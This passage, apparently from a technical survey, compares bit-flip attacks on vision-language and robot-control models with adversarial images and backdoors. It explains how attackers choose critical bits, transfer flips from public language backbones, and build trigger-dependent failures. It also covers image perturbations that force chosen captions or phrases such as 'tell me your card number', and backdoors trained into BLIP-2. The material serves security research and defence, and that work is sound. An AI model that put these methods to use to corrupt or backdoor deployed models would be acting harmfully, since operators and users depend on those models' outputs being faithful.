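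The main results concern attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer that each compute their own relevance weights. Three cross-attention heads, in the first, fourth and sixth layers, had unusually large effects across tasks involving objects, their states and facial expressions. The head in the first layer shifts attention away from uninformative patches that otherwise attract too much of it. The head in the fourth layer connects a word such as "puppy" with the matching part of the image, while the head in the sixth mostly directs attention away from that part. Other important cross-attention heads were scattered across the first ten layers, and none was in the last two.

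### Does this predict the fault results?

The two studies suggest different results for BLADE. If the last layers matter most, attacking the last two cross-attention layers should work about as well as attacking all 12. If the important heads are in the first ten layers, attacking all 12 should work clearly better. On BLIP-base, the results were almost the same, with an average drift score of 16.3 for the last two layers and 16.1 for all 12.

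This fits the first expectation only weakly. Captions after the BLADE attack were no less faithful than those after random flips in either group, so the comparison may simply reflect an attack that had little effect on cross-attention anywhere. In addition, both studies examined question answering, and the captioner works differently because it has no separate text encoder and its decoder draws on the image directly. Its cross-attention layers correspond most closely to those in the text encoder that Golovanevsky and colleagues studied, but training on a different task may have given the heads different roles.

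GIT is even less similar to BLIP. Golovanevsky and colleagues also examined LLaVA, which, like GIT, processes image and text in one sequence through self-attention. Unlike BLIP's cross-attention, LLaVA's most important attention heads did not link words to the matching parts of the image.

More fundamentally, such studies may fail to predict the effect of faults because they restore correct information to find which states the model relies on, whereas a bit flip introduces a wrong number. A head that normally contributes little can still ruin a caption if a flipped bit makes its output very large. The results for PBS on BLIP-base fit this explanation. Golovanevsky and colleagues found no important heads in the last two cross-attention layers of the question-answering model, yet three flips in the corresponding layers of the captioner made most of what it generated false.

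## What do bit flips do to vision-language models on other tasks?

Other bit-flip studies of vision-language models have measured the effects on answers to questions about images or on a robot's movements. Visual question answering (VQA) is closer to captioning because it relies on the same kinds of model components. Answers are also easier to score than captions because the standard datasets include human answers. Software can compare the model's answers with these, without needing a second AI model to judge how much the meaning has changed.

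Answers in visual question answering (VQA) are usually only one or two words long, so a wrong answer such as "one" doesn't show whether the model has slightly misread the scene or has lost the ability to write a sentence. VQA therefore can't reveal the fluent but false sentences that BLADE is designed to produce.

Some failures only appear in longer text. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) reports that random, temporary hardware errors can make text-only models hallucinate. *BitHydra* (2025), also on text-only models, attacks the end-of-text marker with a few flips to drive up the cost of running the model. If a test cuts answers off after a few words, a model that can't stop writing looks like one that gave a wrong answer.

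VQA scores can also overstate the damage. A rambling answer that contains the right word may get no credit under exact matching, while a caption with the same flaw would still be informative. Still, *SBFA* gives some reason to expect that bit flips that ruin answers also ruin captions, because it found that damaging single flips in text-only models transferred well between tasks.

### Flipping bits found on a public language model

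An attacker may know which language model a VLM uses without ever having seen the VLM's own weights. *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* tested whether this attacker could find damaging bits in the public language model and flip the same positions in the VLM. *Invisible Hands* (2025) had already proposed a similar approach for text-only models, in which the attacker uses any public dataset to search a public model with the same architecture and records the positions to flip later.

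The source models were Llama-2-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. Five methods each selected 64 bits to flip in each model. AttentionBreaker, PBS and GDF (the method from *Invisible Hands*) used 16 passages of Wikipedia text. DNL and 1-DNL needed no real text, and none of the five methods used images.

The researchers then flipped each bit, one at a time, in three VLMs built on each language model. The Llama-2 group had three Prismatic models with different image encoders, the Mistral group had BakLLaVA-1 and two versions of Idefics2, and the Gemma group had three PaliGemma models. The setup description lists first-generation PaliGemma models, but the results name PaliGemma 2, the generation built on Gemma 2. Training had changed the language weights in many of the VLMs, so the same position could hold a different number than in the source model.

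Each damaged VLM answered 300 questions, 100 from each of three datasets, in at most 16 tokens. The study measured the relative accuracy drop,

RAD = 1 − (accuracy after the flip / accuracy before it).

A model whose accuracy falls from 80 to 40 percent has a RAD of 0.5. The table shows how many of each method's 64 bits at least halved accuracy. A range means the number differed among the three VLMs.

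| Selection method | Llama-2 VLMs | Mistral VLMs | Gemma-2 VLMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttentionBreaker | 64 | 62–63 | 0 |
| PBS | 2 | 33–46 | 5–6 |
| 1-DNL | 9 | 9–12 | 0 |
| GDF | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| DNL | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The Llama-2 column has no ranges, even though the three Prismatic models use different image encoders, so the choice of encoder seems to matter little when the flip is in the language backbone.

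No method was best on every model. AttentionBreaker almost always succeeded on the Llama-2 and Mistral groups but found nothing useful on Gemma, where only PBS caused severe damage. The researchers suspect, but did not test, that activation outliers explain part of the difference. These are positions in the network's internal vectors with much larger values than the rest, so a wrong weight multiplied by one of them produces a large error.

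At first sight, the VLMs look more fragile than the language models inside them. On Llama-2-7B itself, only one of AttentionBreaker's 64 bits halved accuracy, compared with all 64 in the VLMs. But the two tests aren't equivalent. The language model took a multiple-choice exam with four options, on which guessing earns 25 percent. Its intact score was 47.1 percent, so falling to the level of guessing gives

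RAD = 1 − 25 / 47.1 = 0.47,

which is just short of the threshold. The VLMs answered open questions, where a broken model can score close to zero.

Other measurements confirm that the flips damaged the language model. Sixty-one of the 64 flips raised its perplexity from 8.4 to over 1,000. With 60 of them, its most likely first token was something other than A, B, C or D on at least 90 percent of questions. The exam score must therefore have come from comparing only the four letters with each other, even when another token was more likely. A captioner doesn't choose from a list of options, so perplexity is probably a better guide than the exam score to how such a flip would affect a caption.

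The way the study stored its weights may have made the flips more harmful. It used one int8 scale for each weight matrix, set by the largest weight in the matrix, while Haider and colleagues' method sets a scale for each row. If the largest weight in a matrix is 1.0 and the largest in a particular row is 0.1, a sign-bit flip in that row changes a weight by about 1.0 with a matrix-wide scale and about 0.1 with a row scale. Flipping some of the 64 bits might do much less damage in a model with row scales.

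### When one answer fits every question

The same study also measured output string dominance, the share of inputs that produce the most common output, because accuracy doesn't show what a damaged model writes instead of the right answer. But it compared only the first token of each answer, so if 62 out of 100 answers begin with a line break, dominance is 62 percent.

Most of AttentionBreaker's bits made more than half of the answers begin with the same token. Depending on the model and dataset, 58 to 62 of the 64 bits did so in the Llama-2 VLMs, and 53 to 60 did in the Mistral VLMs. For 34 to 42 bits in the Llama-2 group, at least 90 percent of answers began with the same token. That token was often a line break or the end-of-text marker, so the visible answer may have been blank in those cases.

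An operator could watch for this without knowing any correct answers. Software could count how often each output occurs and raise an alarm when one becomes far more common than the others. A burst of blank answers to unrelated questions would be easy to detect this way.

The alarm would miss some attacks, though. On the Mistral language model, at least 31 of the 64 PBS bits halved accuracy without any single output reaching a majority. The alarm could also go off when the damage is small. On Llama-2-7B, at least 14 PBS bits produced a dominant output although accuracy fell by less than a tenth. That output was usually "A", a normal reply to a multiple-choice question. The study doesn't report dominance for the intact models, so it is unclear how much of this repetition the flips caused. A model biased toward "A" could give that answer nearly 50 percent of the time without any fault.

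The first token would be a poor signal for captions because so many ordinary captions begin with "a". A monitor would have to compare whole sentences, or at least their nouns and verbs. That might catch a captioner that writes only "a man" for every photograph, but it wouldn't catch one that reports two people as one while still varying its captions from scene to scene.

### Seven flips in LLaVA

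Before writing *RIFT* with a third researcher, Khalil and Hoque (2025) used reinforcement learning in *FlipLLM* to attack three text-only models and LLaVA 1.6, a VLM with 7 billion parameters, all in int8. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually favors the actions that led to higher rewards.

The search first looks for a weak layer. It scores every weight by

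S = 0.5 · |gradient| + 0.5 · |weight|,

after bringing the gradients and weights of each layer to a common scale. Then it flips the top bits of the highest-scoring 0.1 percent of weights in one layer, measures accuracy, restores the layer and moves on to the next. The layer whose damage hurts accuracy most becomes the only target.

The second part reduces this large set of flips to a small one. At each of 50 steps, the program adds a weight to the set, removes one or swaps one for another, then measures the model's accuracy with the top bits of those weights flipped. It stores a Q-value, an estimate of how good each action is in each situation, and updates it with the reward. It usually takes the action with the highest Q-value, but one time in ten it tries a random one, which can help when the search is stuck. On Llama 3.1 8B, this method got down to five flips, while a simpler search that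 always took the best immediate step stopped at 15.

The reward in the paper is

r = −(1 − accuracy) / number of flips.

The minus sign in the reward seems to be a mistake. Seven flips that reduce accuracy to 0.5 percent get a reward of −0.142, while seven harmless flips that leave it at 78.2 percent get −0.031, so a program that maximizes the reward would choose the harmless flips. Khalil and Hoque presumably used the opposite sign in their code, since the reported attack works.

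On VQAv2, a dataset of questions about everyday photographs, an average of seven bit flips lowered LLaVA's score from 78.2 to 0.5 percent. On TextVQA, which asks about text visible in images, the score fell from 62.5 to 0.3 percent. The table compares the attacks on VQAv2.

| Attack on LLaVA 1.6 | Flips | Score afterward |
|---|---|---|
| FlipLLM | 7 | 0.5% |
| GenBFA | 7 | 0.6% |
| Gradient-based search | 1,150 | 75.1% |
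| Random top-bit flips in the same layer | 10,000 | 77.8% |

GenBFA is an evolutionary attack by Das and colleagues, who also developed AttentionBreaker. It did as much damage to LLaVA as the reinforcement learning attack with the same number of flips, but took 48 hours rather than 22. The gradient-based result looks surprisingly weak. In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, PBS, which also uses gradients, found dozens of bits that could each halve the accuracy of a Mistral-based VLM. A better gradient search might have done far more damage to LLaVA.

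LLaVA had probably stopped giving usable answers, because confusion about the images alone would not push its score as low as 0.5 percent. VQAv2 contains many yes-or-no questions, so a model that always answered "yes" would score much higher. Khalil and Hoque show no examples of LLaVA's output, but the text-only results also suggest this kind of failure. Llama 3.1 8B fell to 0.21 percent on a four-option exam where random guessing would score about 25 percent. In captioning, these flips are likely to produce something closer to the gibberish or blank output of PBS than to BLADE's fluent errors.

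Khalil and Hoque report that the critical bits were mainly in attention projections (the weight matrices inside attention layers) and in normalization layers, which rescale the numbers passed between layers. Few were in feed-forward weights. Khalil and Hoque don't say whether LLaVA's critical bits were in its image encoder or its language backbone, which would matter a great deal for a comparison with BLIP-2.

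Other work doesn't support a general rule about where critical bits are located. *SBFA* found them spread over many layers and types of weights. In the BLADE experiments, captions became much less faithful when the attack could reach weights outside the attention layers, most of them in feed-forward layers. FlipLLM also narrows its search to a single layer early on, so it can easily miss critical bits in other layers.

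### Robots that fail after a few flips

The vision-language-action (VLA) models that control robots share much of their design with VLMs, but an error in one movement changes what the camera sees next. Gao and colleagues found that the number of flips needed to make the robot fail depends strongly on how the model produces its movements:

- **Tokens.** OpenVLA picks one of 256 values for each part of a movement, much as a captioner picks words. Between one and five flips reduced its success to zero on four sets of simulated tasks.
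- **Direct output.** OpenVLA-OFT computes several movements at once as plain numbers. A single flip in its small output component was enough.
- **Flow matching.** π0 and π0.5 begin with random numbers and refine them step by step into a movement. Here it took about 100 to 300 flips.

On one set of tasks, three chosen bit flips cut OpenVLA's success rate from 88 percent to zero in 50 attempts, while 300 random flips left it at 80 percent. The flow-matching models were more resistant. Their refinement steps may explain this, but Gao and colleagues, who looked into it, don't claim to have shown it. The number of flips needed also depended on the search objective. With a less suitable objective, it took about 1,000 flips to stop π0.

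The flips in OpenVLA shifted the average movement by 0.105 at each step, compared with a typical movement of 0.169. Such errors build up over roughly 200 steps, and the model failed on the set with the longest tasks after a single flip. Errors have less time to build up in a ten-word caption, but the captioning model has no chance to correct them, whereas a robot that misses a cup may still see it and reach again.

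In one test, three flips chosen to change one part of the movement reversed OpenVLA's command to open or close the gripper in 99 percent of steps, while the arm's motion hardly changed. This resembles a fluent but false caption, because the movements were still smooth and plausible but had one detail wrong. Gao and colleagues measured this on recorded scenes, not in complete tasks, but it shows that flips in a token-based model can alter one part of the output and leave the rest largely unchanged.

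The team also tested a physical robot arm, which had to place a block in a bowl. The intact model succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts. With the equivalent of 100 random flips it succeeded in 16, and with 100 chosen flips it succeeded in none. The comparison somewhat favors the chosen flips, because nearly all of them were sign bits in the output layer, while the random ones could land on any bit in any layer. A fairer control would have flipped random sign bits in the output layer.

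Random flips are harmless only in some number formats. In a 16-bit floating-point version of OpenVLA-OFT, ten or more random flips were enough to produce invalid numbers. In *FlipVLA* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which also used 16-bit weights, 68 random flips reduced the same model's success rate from 98 percent to zero. The int8 results therefore don't show that a captioner running in 16-bit format is safe from random flips.

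### A failure that depends on the picture

Zhao and colleagues used 68 chosen flips to make a robot fail only when a particular object, such as a red mug, was in view. Sixty of the flips turned one internal channel into a detector for the object, and the other eight amplified its signal until it disturbed the robot's movements. In OpenVLA-OFT, both sets were in the projector, which converts image features into input for the language model.

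Success on one set of tasks fell from 97 to 10 percent when the mug was in view, but was 98 percent without it. Across two models and four sets of tasks, success in ordinary scenes never dropped by more than 1.5 percentage points. Mugs in most other colors had little effect, although an orange one caused some detector errors.

Gao and colleagues had tried something similar, with a checkerboard pattern as the trigger, but failed because their flips also ruined performance in ordinary scenes. *FlipVLA* probably succeeded partly because of its separate detector. When Zhao and colleagues applied PBS to the same part of the model without that separation, the attack had almost no effect.

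The main weakness of the BLADE experiments was that they needed a new search for each photograph, whereas *FlipVLA* used one fixed set of flips and tested it on arrangements of objects that the search had not used. A captioner might be vulnerable to a similar attack, with flips that have no effect until a certain object appears and then corrupt the description. BLIP-2's bridge would need a different construction, because its final projection is a single layer and the detector requires two layers with a nonlinear step between them. The Q-Former's feed-forward layers have that form. However, *FlipVLA* only made a robot fail, which is easier than making a captioner write a specific falsehood in good English.

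### What would carry over to BLIP-2?

The attack through a public language model seems well suited to BLIP-2, which uses OPT unchanged. The flips worked in that experiment even though the language weights of most of the VLMs may have differed from those of their source models. If an attacker and an operator quantize OPT in the same way, their copies will store the same integers, and a flip will change the weight by the same amount in both.

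BLIP-2 is public, so an attacker could also search it directly. Searching OPT instead becomes useful when an operator has tuned BLIP-2 on private data. If the operator kept OPT frozen, as Li and colleagues did, the tuned image encoder and Q-Former would be secret, but anyone could still download and study the language backbone.

There is some evidence that OPT contains dangerous bits. The single-bit failures that *Rotated Robustness* traced in OPT-125M all involved the same internal channel. Activations there reached about 6, while those around it mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. If a sign-bit flip changes a weight by 0.128, the immediate error is

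0.128 × 6 = 0.77

in that channel, but at most 0.026 in an ordinary one. PBS needed no more than 18 flips to push perplexity above 100 in any of the eight undefended models, OPT-125M among them. The study did not include OPT-2.7B or OPT-6.7B, and Gemma's resistance is a reminder that fragility varies between models.

The input could also matter. The Q-Former's vectors are quite unlike the Wikipedia passages used to select the bits, so a channel that is an outlier on text may behave differently on these vectors. The flips remained effective in the transfer experiment, where the VLMs also fed image features to their backbones, but none of those VLMs was built on OPT.

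No published study has tested this transfer on BLIP-2. A simple experiment would be to run PBS and AttentionBreaker on OPT-2.7B with ordinary text, flip the highest-ranked bits one by one in BLIP-2, and caption a few hundred photographs each time. A run with the same quantization and no flips would supply the baseline. Judging by the question-answering results, the most damaging bits would probably produce blank or repetitive captions. Lower-ranked bits might be more interesting, because flipping one could change a noun without breaking OPT's grammar.

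## How do corrupted weights compare with adversarial images?

An attacker can make a captioner misdescribe a photograph by altering the photograph instead of the model's memory. An adversarial image contains changes, usually too small for people to notice, that cause an intact model to misread it. Researchers had attacked captioners this way for years before BLADE, and they have measured the effect on BLIP-2 with the standard caption metrics.

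### Making an adversarial image

A digital photograph stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. At BLIP-2's input size of 224 by 224 pixels, that makes 150,528 numbers. The attacker adds a change δ to each of them and keeps every change within a limit ε:

|δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i.

A common limit on the change to each pixel value in an adversarial image is 8/255, which is eight brightness levels, or about three percent of the full range. A value of 120 can then become anything from 112 to 128.

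To find the changes, attackers use the same kind of gradient as in a bit-flip search, but they compute it for the pixels and leave the weights alone. The usual method, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats the step

δ ← clip(δ + η · sign(∂L/∂δ), −ε, ε),

where η is the step size and "clip" cuts every change back to the limit. This version raises the loss L, and subtracting the gradient term lowers it. With steps of one brightness level, a pixel value whose gradient keeps the same sign reaches the limit of 8/255 after eight steps.

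Such small changes can have a large effect because there are so many of them. To a first approximation, the loss changes by the sum of gᵢ · δᵢ over all pixel values, the same product of gradient and change that ranks bit flips. Suppose every gradient has a magnitude of 0.001, an invented figure. If every value moves by 8/255 in the direction that raises the loss, the total is

150,528 × 0.001 × 0.0314 = 4.7.

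In the earlier example, a rise of 4.7 would reduce the probability of the word "two" from 62 percent to less than 1 percent. With random directions, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical total is about 0.012. A bit-flip attack may alter only about 20 weights, so tiny changes can't add up to an effect like this, and each change has to be large.

The choice of loss determines what the attacker needs to know. A caption loss, such as the cross-entropy of a particular sentence, requires gradients through the entire captioner. An encoder loss measures how far the image encoder's output moves, so the attacker doesn't need the language backbone. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong caption, while a targeted attack steers the model toward a caption the attacker has chosen. In a transfer attack, the attacker can't inspect the victim model, so they calculate the changes to the image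 on a public model, called the surrogate, and hope the victim will miscaption the image too.

Early work on captioners attacked older network designs. Haider and colleagues describe a 2022 attack by Aafaq and colleagues that used a generative network to shift the image encoder's features until the caption moved closer to a target. *OT-Attack* (2023) calculated its changes on ALBEF, a model that matches images with texts, and then had BLIP caption 10,000 altered COCO images. Some of the captions were wrong and others were nonsensical.

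### An attack through the image encoder

*Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025) reports a full set of caption metrics for BLIP-2. The attack works on CLIP-ViT-L, an image encoder that OpenAI trained to match images with texts, and disturbs both the attention weights in the encoder's last layer and its output vectors. It uses no captions or language model.

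The attention part multiplies each attention weight for the original image by the corresponding weight for the altered image and averages the products over all pairs of patches. The attack minimizes this average, so patches that were important for the original image lose their influence. The other part is meant to push the output vectors away from their original values. As printed, it would do the reverse, because it adds the distance between the old and new vectors to a total that the attack minimizes. The sign is probably a mistake, since the accompanying text describes pushing the vectors apart.

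The attack ran for 250 steps with a limit of 8/255. BLIP-2 then captioned 1,000 random photographs from COCO and Flickr30k. For comparison, the team also ran Co-Attack and SGA, two attacks designed to disrupt image-text matching. The table gives the scores multiplied by 100. BLEU counts matching word sequences (single words for BLEU-1, up to four words for BLEU-4), and METEOR also accepts synonyms. ROUGE measures overlap in wording, and SPICE compares the objects, attributes and relations in the captions.

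| Photographs and attack | BLEU-1 | BLEU-4 | METEOR | ROUGE | CIDEr | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, no attack | 76.0 | 37.3 | 28.2 | 58.9 | 129.1 | 22.6 |
| COCO, Co-Attack | 66.5 | 29.0 | 23.8 | 52.6 | 98.1 | 17.9 |
| COCO, SGA | 66.4 | 26.5 | 22.4 | 50.7 | 88.1 | 16.4 |
| COCO, output vectors only | 48.2 | 9.3 | 12.7 | 35.3 | 19.4 | 5.9 |
| COCO, attention only | 40.2 | 6.0 | 9.4 | 30.4 | 7.9 | 2.6 |
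| COCO, both | 40.0 | 5.6 | 8.8 | 29.5 | 7.2 | 2.5 |
| Flickr30k, no attack | 70.0 | 28.7 | 21.8 | 50.6 | 67.4 | 15.7 |
| Flickr30k, Co-Attack | 65.0 | 22.9 | 19.0 | 45.6 | 52.0 | 13.3 |
| Flickr30k, SGA | 61.7 | 19.5 | 17.2 | 43.1 | 41.8 | 11.3 |
| Flickr30k, both | 36.0 | 3.6 | 6.6 | 24.6 | 3.3 | 1.8 |

(The published BLEU-1 score in the last row is a tenth of the value shown here. It is almost certainly a misprint, because it would be far below the BLEU-2 score for the same captions.)

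The combined attack cut CIDEr on COCO by 94 percent, compared with 32 percent for SGA. BLEU-1 fell less because a caption of the wrong scene still shares words such as "a" and "on" with the human captions, and CIDEr gives those words little weight. Disturbing attention alone did nearly as much damage as the combination. Silva and colleagues attribute this to the importance of spatial relations in captioning.

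Co-Attack and SGA normally alter both the image and the text, but here they had no caption to alter. This probably doesn't explain most of their deficit, because restricting SGA to the image lowered its success rate only from 99.1 to 94.1 percent in the study's matching tests on Flickr30k.

It is less clear which BLIP-2 the team attacked, because two footnotes name different checkpoints. Both use Flan-T5-XL as the language model instead of OPT, but one has the ViT-L encoder and the other apparently has BLIP-2's larger standard encoder. If the target had ViT-L, the attack had direct access to the component it disturbed. If it had the larger encoder, this was a transfer attack. Direct access seems more likely, because the method transferred poorly in the same study. Images computed on one CLIP model made three other models miss the correct text only 2 to 6 percent of the time.

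The five published examples used photographs of a skier, two girls with donuts and three kinds of food. After the attention attack, some captions described grapes in a glass of water or a painting of a woman with a flower in her hair. Another kept repeating the phrase "black and white image". The model's language backbone had intact weights, so this repetition supports the earlier expectation that unfamiliar image vectors alone can disrupt a sentence. The weaker SGA attack produced captions closer to the photographs, such as "a piece of bread in an oven" for cinnamon rolls in an oven.

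Of the bit-flip attacks, PBS is more like the attention attack than BLADE is, since PBS and the attention attack both push the model's output as far from normal as they can. For BLIP-2 with OPT-6.7B on COCO, Haider and colleagues report an average faithfulness rating of 45 out of 100 after one PBS flip and 18.5 after ten. BLADE's captions stayed at about 81 or above. No formula converts these ratings into CIDEr, but the attention attack's captions are evidently much further from the photographs than BLADE's.

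### An attack that left BLIP-2 unchanged

In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) found the opposite at twice the limit, 16/255. They tested four VLMs, including BLIP-2 with OPT-2.7B, on three photographs and four images of text, such as a bill and a chat window. They tried to make the models output one of seven phrases, such as "tell me your card number".

Their method first takes 2,000 gradient steps to produce an abstract image that pushes a group of two to four VLMs, always including BLIP-2, toward the target phrase. It then uses a ready-made network called AnyAttack to convert that image into faint noise, and adds the noise to an ordinary picture. Seven phrases, three groups of VLMs and seven pictures gave 147 altered pictures. BLIP-2 answered 15 questions about each, and the researchers compared all 2,205 answers with its answers about the original pictures.

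They detected no change in any of them. The other three VLMs changed their wording markedly in 98.6 to 100 percent of pairs, and an AI judge rated the change as substantial or complete in 56 to 79 percent, depending on the model.

Liu and Lao offer three possible causes and did not test them:

- **The conversion to noise.** AnyAttack's network may have removed the part of the signal that works on BLIP-2.
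- **Smoothing and compression.** BLIP-2's software shrinks the pictures from 448 to 224 pixels, and the Q-Former then condenses the image into 32 vectors.
- **Unequal gradients.** BLIP-2's gradients may have been smaller than those of the other VLMs, so the optimization may have favored the others.

Shrinking the picture could matter a good deal, because each new pixel averages four old ones. If the noise shifts those four by +16, −16, +16 and −16 levels, the average doesn't change. The Q-Former is a less convincing explanation. The BLIP-2 model tested by Silva and colleagues also has one, yet half as much noise reduced its CIDEr score to nearly zero. The suggestion in *VisInject* that such a bottleneck may protect a VLM without extra training therefore looks premature.

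BLIP-2's inclusion in the optimization also matters less than it seems to, because its gradients were used to optimize the abstract image but not the noise in the final pictures. Liu and Lao propose giving BLIP-2 the abstract image directly. If its answers change, AnyAttack's network probably caused the null result.

A result of exactly zero may have a more mundane explanation. The OPT versions of BLIP-2 have no training in following instructions, so a request to extract all the text from a screenshot might produce a blank or stock answer that never changes, whatever the picture shows. The researchers published every pair of answers, so this is easy to check. Heavy blurring would be another useful control, since a model that gives the same answers about blurred pictures isn't using much of the image.

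### When the attacker can't inspect the captioner

Transfer attacks work very well on some captioners and poorly on others. In *Chain of Attack*, Xie, Bie and colleagues (2025) tried to make five models describe ordinary photographs with unrelated captions from COCO. They calculated the changes to the photographs on a public CLIP model, without access to the five models' weights.

For each photograph, the team prepared a target caption and had an image generator draw a matching picture. They then ran 100 PGD steps with a limit of 8/255. At each step, a small public captioner describes the current altered image, and the software blends the vector of the image with the vector of that description:

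F = α · (image vector) + (1 − α) · (text vector).

The next change moves this blend closer to the target's blend and further from the original's. In one example, the intermediate descriptions go from a bird in a park to boys playing baseball, though a person would still see a bird in the image.

GPT-4 compared each victim's caption with the original description and the target caption. The table shows how often the victim produced roughly the target caption, and how often it produced any caption unrelated to the original.

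| Victim model | Chosen caption | Any unrelated caption |
|---|---|---|
| ViECap | 98.4% | 99.5% |
| UniDiffuser | 94.2% | 98.9% |
| SmallCap | 56.8% | 66.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 billion parameters | 14.5% | 28.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 13 billion parameters | 12.3% | 24.3% |

Xie and colleagues conclude that larger models resist better, but the image encoder may matter more than the number of parameters. The two versions of LLaVA share an encoder, which is larger than the surrogate's, and nearly doubling the size of the language model lowered the attack's success rate by only two points. The attack was not tested on BLIP-2, whose standard encoder also differs from the surrogate's, so the figures for ViECap don't reliably predict how BLIP-2 would fare.

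Raising the noise limit from 8/255 to 32/255 increased the similarity between LLaVA-7B's captions and the targets only from 48.7 to 49.3 on a scale of 100. The problem is apparently the direction of the changes to the image, which suits the surrogate model better than the victim model.

The judge's instructions also set a different standard from BLADE's. In one published example, the original description has a boy holding a large fish, and the victim model's caption changes the boy to a man. GPT-4 classified this as a minor substitution and scored the attack as a failure. BLADE's best-known result, in which two people on a bench became one man, would probably fail this test as well, although that kind of change produces a high drift score.

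### Control over the new caption

An attacker with full access to the captioner can choose much of what it writes. *CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) attacked BLIP with a universal perturbation, a single noise pattern that works on many photographs. The method finds the patches that most often receive high attention across 20 photographs. It then adjusts the pixels in those patches, making the same change to every photograph, to lower the loss on a sentence such as "a picture of a balloon".

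Changing seven of the image's 576 patches produced an overall success rate of 94 to 96 percent, according to Parekh. With three patches, success depended heavily on the word, at 78 percent for "balloon" and 24 percent for "dough". With seven, those rates were 92 and 86 percent. Each test used only 50 unseen photographs, so differences of a few points mean little.

The attack seems to count as a success as long as the caption contains the chosen word. One published caption, "a person on a motorcycle with a bottle", includes the target word "bottle" in what looks like a description of the actual scene. The attack also sets no limit on how much pixels inside the seven patches may change. The patches cover only 1.2 percent of the image, but the noise in them can be plainly visible.

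Other studies claim finer control. *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that invisible changes to an image can determine each token of a VLM's output. *VIP* (2025) presents an attack that hides a chosen region from a VLM while preserving the meaning of the rest of the image. It could be used, for example, to remove one person from the description of a bench. Adversarial images, like corrupted weights, can therefore produce a fluent caption with one false detail.

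Attackers have much less control over the output when they lose access to the victim's gradients or pass the signal through another network. Across all four VLMs, Liu and Lao changed the wording of two thirds of the answers, but only 50 of the 6,615 answers contained anything related to the intended phrase, and two contained the phrase itself. Counting every changed answer as a success would hide this difference.

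### Flipped bits and altered images side by side

| | Flipped weight bits | Adversarial image |
|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The weights, or at least a public copy of the language backbone, and a way to flip chosen bits in memory | The image before captioning, and gradients from the victim or a similar model |
| What changes | A few stored weights, often by a large amount | Most pixel values slightly, or a few patches strongly |
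| Persistence | Until someone reloads the weights | As long as the altered file is in use; the model stays intact |
| Inputs affected | Potentially every image; no captioning study has measured this | The altered image, or every image that carries a universal pattern |
| Control over the new caption | BLADE accepts any caption far enough from the reference | Strong with the victim's gradients, often weak without them |
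| Fluency | High with BLADE, low with PBS | Usually high, with some repetition |
| Transfer | The same bits damaged several VLMs with the same type of language backbone, in question answering | 12 to 98 percent success in the tests by Xie and colleagues |
| Cost | 321 seconds per photograph for BLADE, plus the hardware attack | 100 to 250 gradient steps per photograph in the studies above |
| Where a defender could look | The stored weights, compared with a clean copy | The image, for example by checking whether slight blurring changes the caption |

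The rows on access and persistence follow from where the attacker intervenes. Someone who posts a picture on a website controls its pixels but not the server that captions it. An attacker who can disturb that server's memory may damage captions for people who never saw an altered picture. An altered picture can also spread, because every site that copies the file copies the attack.

Several of the other differences may only reflect what researchers have tried so far. A bit-flip attack on a captioner could aim at a chosen caption if its search rewarded that caption, just as the text-only attack *TFL* already aims at a chosen false answer. An image attack could also use BLADE's objective and stop as soon as the caption is fluent and far enough from the reference.

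Altering images probably takes less computation than corrupting weights. BLADE may generate 1,000 captions for each photograph, one for every candidate flip it tests. An attack on the image encoder generates no captions during its search, and each step takes one forward and one backward pass through the encoder. A universal attack takes more computation at first, but its result can be reused on many pictures. In *VisInject*, each abstract image took 7 to 19 minutes on an Nvidia H200, a recent data-center processor, and adding the noise to another photograph took seconds.

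### Twenty bits and 150,528 pixel values

BLADE's standard budget seems much smaller than an image attack's. The attacker may flip 20 bits in the entire model, and the language backbone of the smaller BLIP-2 alone has 2.7 billion weights, which occupy about 22 billion bits in int8. An image attacker may change all 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 image, each by at most three percent.

Corrupting weights alters a smaller share of its target than an adversarial image does, but each change can be larger. Twenty bit flips alter about one in a billion of the backbone's bits, or one in 2.7 million of the 53 million bits in the Q-Former's last two cross-attention layers, which appear to be the only bits BLADE could flip in its main BLIP-2 experiments. Flipping a sign bit moves a weight by 128 steps, half the range of an 8-bit integer, while an adversarial image moves each pixel value by at most eight.

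The number of possible attacks gives yet another ratio. Specifying one choice of 20 bits in the model takes about 630 binary digits. A pixel value with a limit of 8/255 has up to 17 options, from −8 to +8, so specifying one altered image takes

150,528 × log₂ 17 ≈ 615,000 binary digits.

By this measure, the image attacker has about a thousand times as much freedom, but the figure does not measure how many of the possible images would fool the captioner.

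A limit on pixel changes roughly approximates what people would notice, while a flip budget reflects how hard it is to cause precise errors in memory, where nobody would see them. A single weight is also used to process every image, whereas a pixel affects only the image it belongs to. A larger budget doesn't guarantee a stronger attack of either kind. BLADE's drift score stayed nearly flat between 1 and 100 flips, and quadrupling the pixel limit did little to strengthen the attack by Xie and colleagues.

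A fairer comparison would fix the outcome and measure how many bit flips, or how many brightness levels, an attacker needs to put a false detail into half of the captions. Flips and brightness levels still could not be converted into each other, but each number could be weighed against how hard it is to achieve in practice.

### Backdoors trained into BLIP-2

A backdoor combines features of both attacks. The attacker trains or retrains the model to behave normally unless the input contains a trigger, in which case it produces an output the attacker chose. The change is in the weights and persists, as in a bit-flip attack, but the captions go wrong only for certain pictures, as with an adversarial image.

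*Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* (2025) tested several older backdoor methods on BLIP-2. The table gives the CIDEr score on ordinary photographs and the success rate when the trigger is present.

| Backdoor method | CIDEr, Flickr8k | Success, Flickr8k | CIDEr, COCO | Success, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 119.7 | – | 144.5 | – |
| BadNet | 114.3 | 70.9% | 138.8 | 94.7% |
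| Blended | 118.7 | 100.0% | 141.1 | 100.0% |
| ShadowCast | 119.6 | 83.7% | 139.2 | 83.3% |
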